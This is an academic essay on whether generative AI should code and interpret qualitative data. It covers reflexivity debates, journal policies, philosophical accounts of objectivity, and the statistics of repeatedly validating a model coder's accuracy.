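Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (2026) concedes more to the letter than most replies do. Greenhalgh endorses the letter's core concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but denies that they justify rejecting every use of AI. Greenhalgh argues that the debate should be about epistemic authority, or who has the standing to decide what the data show. This separates analysis led by AI, which the letter's arguments count against, from analysis led by people who use AI. *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* similarly distinguishes amplifying human analysis from substituting for it.

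The distinction addresses the weakest point of the argument from reflexivity, but it can be hard to apply. The researchers who tried DeTAILS on Reddit discussions could change anything, but made no measurable change to the model's themes. Whether they led the analysis depends on how much they thought about the themes before accepting them, which the records of their edits can't show.

*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI systems that software developers want, carefully divided the work between models and people. Models searched a large collection of text for patterns and applied codes, while people judged what the patterns meant. The paper reports that the team never delegated interpretive authority, but acknowledges that its procedure is in tension with reflexive thematic analysis. A signatory would say that the team did delegate some interpretation, because deciding that several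 remarks form a pattern is already a reading of them. The paper also recommends using agreement between different models as a check on validity. This check makes sense if codes can be right or wrong, so the procedure seems closer to content analysis than to reflexive work.

### Which models, and at what cost

In *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026) object that the letter treats "generative AI" as one method, when the term covers many models, including open ones that researchers can configure themselves. They place these models in a longer history of computational text analysis and suggest that a model could propose alternative readings or look for cases that don't fit an interpretation (negative cases). For the care worker study, a researcher might ask the model to find every worker who depends on a favour from a manager and complains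 anyway.

This is an effective reply to Couto Teixeira and colleagues, many of whose complaints concern commercial services. It doesn't answer the argument from reflexivity, because an open model on a university computer has no more of a position in the social world than ChatGPT. Searching for negative cases may well be compatible with that argument, but only because the researcher does the interpreting, whatever model she uses. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend holdout validation, which normally means testing a procedure on data that was set aside. As with agreement between models, it is unclear what such a test would measure if researchers reject the idea of a correct coding.

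The differences between models matter more for the objection about social and environmental harms. A small model probably uses less energy than a large one for the same task, but its developers also had to train it, possibly using the same kind of badly paid labour.

Few of the letter's opponents dispute these harms. Goh accepts that they deserve serious attention, and Greenhalgh proposes to deal with them through governance instead of abstention. The signatories consider them especially important "in light of points 1 and 2", the claims about meaning and about human research. If a model contributes nothing to an analysis, even a small harm is reason enough not to use it. A reader who rejects those two claims has to weigh the harms against the benefits. Goh says the classroom transcripts would have occupied two research assistants for most of an academic year, and that without AI much material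 of this kind goes unanalysed, especially where research money is short. The benefit would be much smaller for a reflexive study of 20 interviews.

The objection to the harms of using models applies to every research method, unlike the argument from reflexivity. If the harms are bad enough to rule out using a model to interpret interviews, they should also rule out using one to code 40,000 posts, which takes more computing.

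### Where the argument from reflexivity stops

The argument from reflexivity rests on the view that there is no correct coding to recover, whereas content analysis with a fixed codebook assumes that there is. For example, a researcher writes a rule that a rota posted late in the evening counts as short notice, so that a former care worker and a manager's daughter will code the passage the same way. The less the coder's position affects the coding, the better the codebook works. Even if the argument is sound, a model's lack of a position therefore gives a content analyst no reason to avoid using it as a coder. The model's labels may still not be neutral, and one-sided errors might be a reason to avoid it, but the analyst can measure those errors.

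The letter's title mentions only reflexive research, but De Paoli also quotes a broader claim from the letter, that "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice". The argument from reflexivity can't support such a broad claim. Ernst and Treude (2026) criticise the opposite mistake in software engineering, where people have taken narrow successes as proof that AI could automate qualitative analysis in general. Qualitative research in that field ranges from watching developers at work to applying fixed codes to data mined from software projects, and they argue that AI support has to suit the research strategy.

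Many projects combine reflexive interpretation with fixed codes. A team might develop its codes through a reflexive reading of 20 interviews, then apply them as fixed definitions to thousands of forum posts. The argument against machine interpretation applies only to the reading of the interviews. The team can't use a high agreement score from the posts to show that this reading was right.

Journals and research bodies differ on how far researchers may use AI in qualitative analysis. In guidelines published in March, the management journal *Administrative Science Quarterly* (ASQ, 2026) accepts that using AI to code text with "a deductively derived set of categories may make sense", but argues that relying on it to interpret qualitative data inductively "undermines critical processes of theorizing". Authors must disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for everything they submit. Slides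 from IADR, the International Association for Dental Research, list "analysis of experiences and themes" as an inappropriate use, alongside plagiarism and fabricated references. UCT's more permissive *Use of Generative AI*, the policy of a journal on the University of Cape Town's website, lets authors use AI to assist with data analysis if they describe it in the methods section.

ASQ's distinction between deductive and inductive work is similar to, but not the same as, the distinction between content analysis and reflexive research. A content analyst might have a model propose categories from a few hundred posts, and then test whether people can apply them reliably. The argument from reflexivity gives no reason to object to this, but ASQ's editors might object because the model would be doing some of the theorising. A reflexive researcher might instead interpret the care workers' interviews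 using an existing theory of workplace power, and have a model apply the theory's concepts. ASQ's guidelines seem to allow this, but the letter's signatories would object.

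## Whether a machine judgement is objective

Content analysts want coding that doesn't depend on who does it. A model's labels can seem objective in this sense because the model has no hypothesis to defend, never gets tired and will probably code the care worker's passage the same way tomorrow.

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) points out that calling something objective amounts to telling other people to trust it. She distinguishes eight grounds for that trust and argues that none of them guarantees another. The two that matter most for coding are following a rule without personal discretion and agreement between observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* also discusses freedom from a particular standpoint and truth to the thing measured. A model can be objective in the sense that it follows a coding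 procedure perfectly and still produce false labels.

### Following a rule

A result is objective in what Douglas calls the procedural sense if it comes out the same whoever carries out the procedure. For example, everyone who marks a multiple-choice test with the same key arrives at the same score. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe a related ideal, mechanical objectivity, which led nineteenth-century scientists to make images by mechanical routine instead of personal judgement. The historian Theodore Porter traces the reliance on rules through public administration, including the US Army Corps of Engineers. He argues that officials adopted numerical rules because they lacked the status to have their expert judgement accepted, so they made decisions in a form that the public could inspect.

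A model coder does well by this standard. Two researchers who run the same configuration on the same posts will get nearly the same labels, and neither can label a borderline post to suit the hypothesis they prefer. But researchers still use their discretion when they choose the codes, the model and the prompt, and Douglas notes that even the most rigid procedure has values built into its thresholds and into what it leaves out.

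A student who loses a mark can also check the answer key to see why and argue that the key is wrong. A model's coding can't be challenged in the same way, because the model may not be applying the codebook, even if the researcher publishes it. Mistral 7B, for example, mostly ignored definitions that didn't match the names of the codes. Model coding is therefore uniform, like Porter's rules, but it lacks the openness that gave outsiders a reason to accept those rules.

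### Agreement between observers

The philosopher W.V. Quine held that agreement between observers is what makes science objective. Douglas thinks such agreement counts for more when people reach it without a strict procedure, because more things could have led them to disagree. Agreement can never rule out a shared illusion, and human coders who trained together may share a bias. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence of objectivity. Using several models gives stronger evidence, but all ten configurations that coded the tweets about Congress agreed on the wrong answer.

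The history of the thermometer shows how much researchers can establish from agreement when they have no trusted standard. In Hasok Chang's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early thermometers measured the expansion of a substance such as mercury, air or water. Scientists would have needed a thermometer they already trusted to find out how expansion relates to temperature. The different substances gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points. Scientists chose air because air thermometers agreed best with each other. Air thermometers were therefore reliable, but they did not necessarily track the real temperature best.

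The same rule would have worked badly for the LLM judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, because the most consistent judge also had the strongest bias towards answers in one position.

### Freedom from a standpoint

The philosopher Thomas Nagel uses the phrase "view from nowhere" for a conception of the world that depends on nobody's perspective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a science of this kind is unlikely. A model has no place in the social world from which to see things, but its labels still depend on the human-written texts it learned from and on its developers' choices. Desai and colleagues argue that when a researcher leaves a concept undefined, the model's reading of it belongs to no scholarly tradition and represents no identifiable human perspective. In one respect this is worse than a human coder's bias, because a reader who learns that a manager's daughter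 coded the interviews can at least guess which way she might lean.

Moderate labels aren't necessarily neutral either. Value-neutral objectivity, one of Douglas's senses of the term, means considering the range of values in a dispute and taking a balanced position. This is a good aim for a literature review, but a coder's job is to record where other people stand. The models in Kotte's study were therefore wrong when they made opinion on abortion look more moderate than it was.

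A model has an advantage in what Douglas calls detached objectivity, not letting wishes take the place of evidence. A researcher who has spent three years on a theory about agency workers may start to see complaints everywhere. The model has no stake in the theory, as long as the prompt doesn't reveal it. But the researcher who configures the model does have a stake, and Baumann and colleagues found that the right configuration could produce almost any result.

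### Truth to the thing measured

In the most demanding sense, a claim is objective only if it describes the facts correctly. Some codes can be checked against facts. The care worker either has or hasn't raised a problem with her employer, and someone could ask her. The researcher chooses how to define a complaint, but this doesn't make the label arbitrary. The metre is also a convention, yet the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall and anyone who says 200 is mistaken. Reflexive researchers deny that a theme such as "favours buy silence" has a correct coding, so this test doesn't apply to it.

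The model that wrongly coded relatives' advice as complaints failed this test, however well it followed a procedure. A hundred researchers could run the same configuration and all find the same false gap between agency workers and the others.

Hand coding a random sample would expose the error, unless the coders made it too. Another check, based on Douglas's convergent objectivity, is to reach the same result by independent routes, as a birdwatcher identifies a species by both colour and song. Desai and colleagues give the example of a model that codes how safe people feel in their neighbourhoods. A researcher could check whether its labels are related to the presence of working street lamps. For the care workers, the researcher might use the employer's grievance records. If they showed no difference between the groups, the researcher would have a reason to reread the posts. The records wouldn't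 be conclusive, because agency workers may take their complaints to the agency.

### Neutral instruments and illusions of understanding

Nguyen and Welch (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, examined studies that used models for qualitative analysis. In a passage that De Paoli quotes, they warn of "unwarranted trust" in the ability of models "to act as neutral or objective research instruments". They also reject better prompting as the remedy, arguing that presenting it as one hides the models' limits and blames users for the technology's failures (quoted in Glessmer, 2025, *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*).

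Users are sometimes to blame for a model's errors. Copilot had invented quotes from a set of interviews, but De Paoli got accurate quotes from the same interviews, partly because he divided up the work. Nguyen and Welch still raise a valid concern about objectivity. If a researcher keeps adjusting the prompt until the results look right, the results depend on that researcher's judgement. One way to address this is to test the prompt on a fresh hand-coded sample.

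The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M.J. Crockett make a broader argument about science. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe three ways in which AI tools could make researchers think they understand more than they do:

- In an illusion of explanatory depth, a researcher whose model identifies complaints with 97% accuracy might think she knows why workers complain.
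- In an illusion of exploratory breadth, she might mistake the questions a model can help answer for all the questions worth asking. She could count complaints in 40,000 posts and forget about workers who never post.
- In an illusion of objectivity, she might believe that the model has no standpoint or that it represents everyone's, when its output reflects its training data and developers.

Messeri and Crockett's evidence for such illusions comes mostly from other settings. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about it. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge. These experiments do not show how often the illusions affect researchers who code with models, and Messeri and Crockett list whether expertise protects against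 them as an open question.

Messeri and Crockett's historical argument about objectivity is more persuasive. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared standpoint for a neutral one, and the mistake became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined them. Messeri and Crockett fear that reliance on a few AI tools could bring back this uniformity, though they consider the risks low for routine tasks and for work that researchers could do themselves.

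### What defenders of model coders can reply

Human coders are biased too, so there is no neutral alternative to a model. De Paoli notes that some of the published human analyses in the Copilot experiment also contained quotes missing from the data, and nobody proposes abandoning qualitative research for that reason. This is a good reply to anyone who demands an unbiased model, but it doesn't show that human and machine biases do equal harm.

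If twenty teams compared agency workers with other workers, each using its own human coders, some coders would exaggerate the gap and others would understate it, so averaging the studies would remove much of the error. If all twenty teams instead used the configuration that produced the false gap of 7 points, the average would also be wrong by 7 points. Replicating a study with the same model would therefore seem to confirm the mistake.

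Human coders can also argue with each other. Douglas calls a result interactively objective if it has survived open discussion, and draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, whose conditions for such discussion include taking up criticism and sharing intellectual authority equally. A model can contribute to some extent. GPT-3.5's explanation persuaded Chew and colleagues that its label for the tweet about DACA was defensible. But a researcher has to act on any criticism of the model by changing the prompt or the codebook, and the workers who adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions were not sharing authority equally with it.

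Defenders can also point out that researchers can record a configuration and run it again. With a saved open-weight model, a critic could test five years later whether it misreads posts by older workers, even if nobody had thought of this during the study. Researchers can't do the same with a student assistant who coded posts in 2019. This advantage depends on researchers publishing the whole configuration, which few do. Messeri and Crockett add that companies often treat their models as trade secrets, which makes them harder to reproduce. Even a successful rerun shows only that the labels came from the stated procedure.

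De Paoli replies that Nguyen and Welch misunderstand the research. He says that he and others study a person and a model together, and adjust that system until the results are good enough. This reply is closer to accepting the warning about neutrality than to rebutting it, because a person still decides what is good enough. His comparison of models to aeroplanes also implies that one test isn't enough, since engineers keep inspecting an aeroplane for as long as it flies.

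### Why a validation goes out of date

The argument for continuing to check a model coder runs as follows:

1. A validation shows how well one configuration labelled one body of texts.
2. Configurations change, because providers update or withdraw models and researchers revise prompts.
3. Texts change, because people start writing about new things or in new ways.
4. When either changes, the model's errors can become more common or change direction.
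5. An old validation is therefore weak evidence about new labels.

Desai and colleagues treat each combination of prompt, model and settings as a separate measuring instrument, because small changes can have large and unpredictable effects.

The claim that errors can change direction has less direct support. No study seems to have followed one project's errors over several years. But Kotte found that Zephyr labelled too few tweets offensive while Mistral and Qwen labelled too many, so a team that switched between Zephyr and either of the others would see its errors change direction.

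The direction can even change when the model stays exactly the same. In the care worker example, the model caught 90% of complaints by directly employed workers and wrongly flagged 5% of their other posts. If the true share of complaints is p,

reported share = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

The model labels 13.5% of posts as complaints when the true share is 10%, and 56% when the true share is 60%. If a pay dispute raised the true share from 30% to 60%, a researcher who had found the model almost exactly right at 30% would underestimate the increase by 4.5 percentage points.

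This argument does not apply to a finished dataset. If a researcher has labelled 40,000 posts and checked a random sample of them, the results of that check will be as valid in ten years as they are today. The argument matters for projects that keep adding texts, and for researchers who adopt a prompt because it worked for someone else. It also applies to human coders, whose habits can drift over a long project.

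### What checking costs

Repeated checks need not use up the time the model was supposed to save, because some of them require no new human coding. When only the configuration changes, the researcher can run the new one on the old hand-coded sample, as long as nobody used that sample to adjust the prompt. People have to code again only when the texts change.

Suppose 20,000 new posts arrive every month, and people code a random sample of 100 without seeing the model's labels. At the speeds that Chew and colleagues recorded, this takes two to four hours, while coding all the posts would take 400 to 800. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of posts, so large projects keep nearly all the time that the model saves. With only 200 new posts a month, the same check would mean coding half of them by hand, and the model would hardly be worth using.

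How much 100 checks can detect depends on how far accuracy has fallen. Suppose the model was 90% accurate when the researcher validated it, and the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the normal approximation, the alarm should go off if accuracy in the sample is below

0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.851

This means 15 or more wrong labels.

| Random checks | Chance of detecting a fall to 80% | Fall to 85% | Fall to 87% |
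|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 51% | 28% |
| 400 | over 99% | 92% | 62% |
| 950 | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |

*Starting from 90% accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Exact figures for 100 checks differ by a few points, because errors come in whole numbers.*

A hundred checks will therefore detect a fall to 80% about nine times in ten, but a fall to 87% only about three times in ten. The researcher can detect a smaller fall by combining several months of checks, but will find it later. Monthly checks also have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. The sensible response to an alarm is to code a few hundred more posts before changing anything.

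### What the checks miss

Overall accuracy can stay the same while the error rates of two groups swap. In the care worker example, the model was 90% accurate overall but made more errors on agency workers' posts. Suppose that a year later it is directly employed workers who often pass on their relatives' advice, and the two groups' error rates have swapped. Accuracy is still 90%, so even a very large check of overall accuracy would not reveal the change. But the labels, which used to show 7 points more complaints among agency workers, now show 7 points more among directly employed workers.

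The researcher has to check each group separately to notice this, which takes more than 100 checks. With 50 posts per group, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 6 points, almost as large as the false gap. With 400 posts per group, it is 2.3 points, and the coding takes 16 to 32 hours.

A random sample of 100 posts is also a poor test of rare codes, because it will contain only about one example of a code that applies to 1% of posts.

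Checks against human labels also miss mistakes that the human coders share with the model, such as those caused by an outdated codebook. Suppose an employer introduces an app for rating shifts, and workers start giving bad shifts one star instead of speaking to a manager. If the codebook counts only problems raised with a manager, the human coders and the model will agree that complaints have fallen, even if workers are just as unhappy as before.

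Someone who works in a care home would be more likely to notice. Douglas notes that such critics need enough competence to judge the work, but a group with too much in common may share the same blind spots. Longino considers a method objective to the extent that it allows "transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change how the research is done. The researchers could show care workers the codebook and some disputed posts every year, and rewrite the definitions when the workers point out something the codes have missed.
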